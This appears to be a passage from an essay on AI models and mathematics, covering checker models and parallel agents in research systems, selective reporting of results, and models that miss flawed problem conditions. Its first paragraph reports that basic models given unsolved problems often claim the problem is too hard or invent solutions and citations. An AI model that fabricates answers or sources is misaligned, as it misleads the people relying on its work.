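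A solver with an everyday problem usually has no checker and much less time. According to Scientific American, a basic model given an unsolved problem often responds that the problem is too hard or invents a solution or citation. The systems in First Proof used other models to check the first model's work and keep it going. Scientific American also reports that, for another open problem, OpenAI prompted a model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents. By contrast, most of the models tested for template use worked alone, and many were small or old.

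Research successes are also a selected sample. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an internal model unavailable to the public. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and 63% of these were complete solutions, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. To calculate an old-method share, an examiner needs the failed attempts, including their working, because a misapplied method appears there and not in a correct proof.

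However, not all the research results came from elaborate systems. One of OpenAI's models disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffolding to search through proof strategies.

GPT-6 Astra also links the two kinds of evidence more directly, because it did well on FrontierMath and had perfect scores on both Yang and Wang's engineering problems and their flawed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 also did well on FrontierMath, but it failed to reject some of the flawed problems. A model that solves very hard problems can therefore also pay careful attention to conditions, but it does not always do so. Researchers could test this in mathematics by giving Astra new method-breaking variants that are no harder than the originals, first with the tools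 and time it has for research and then with the settings that most people use.
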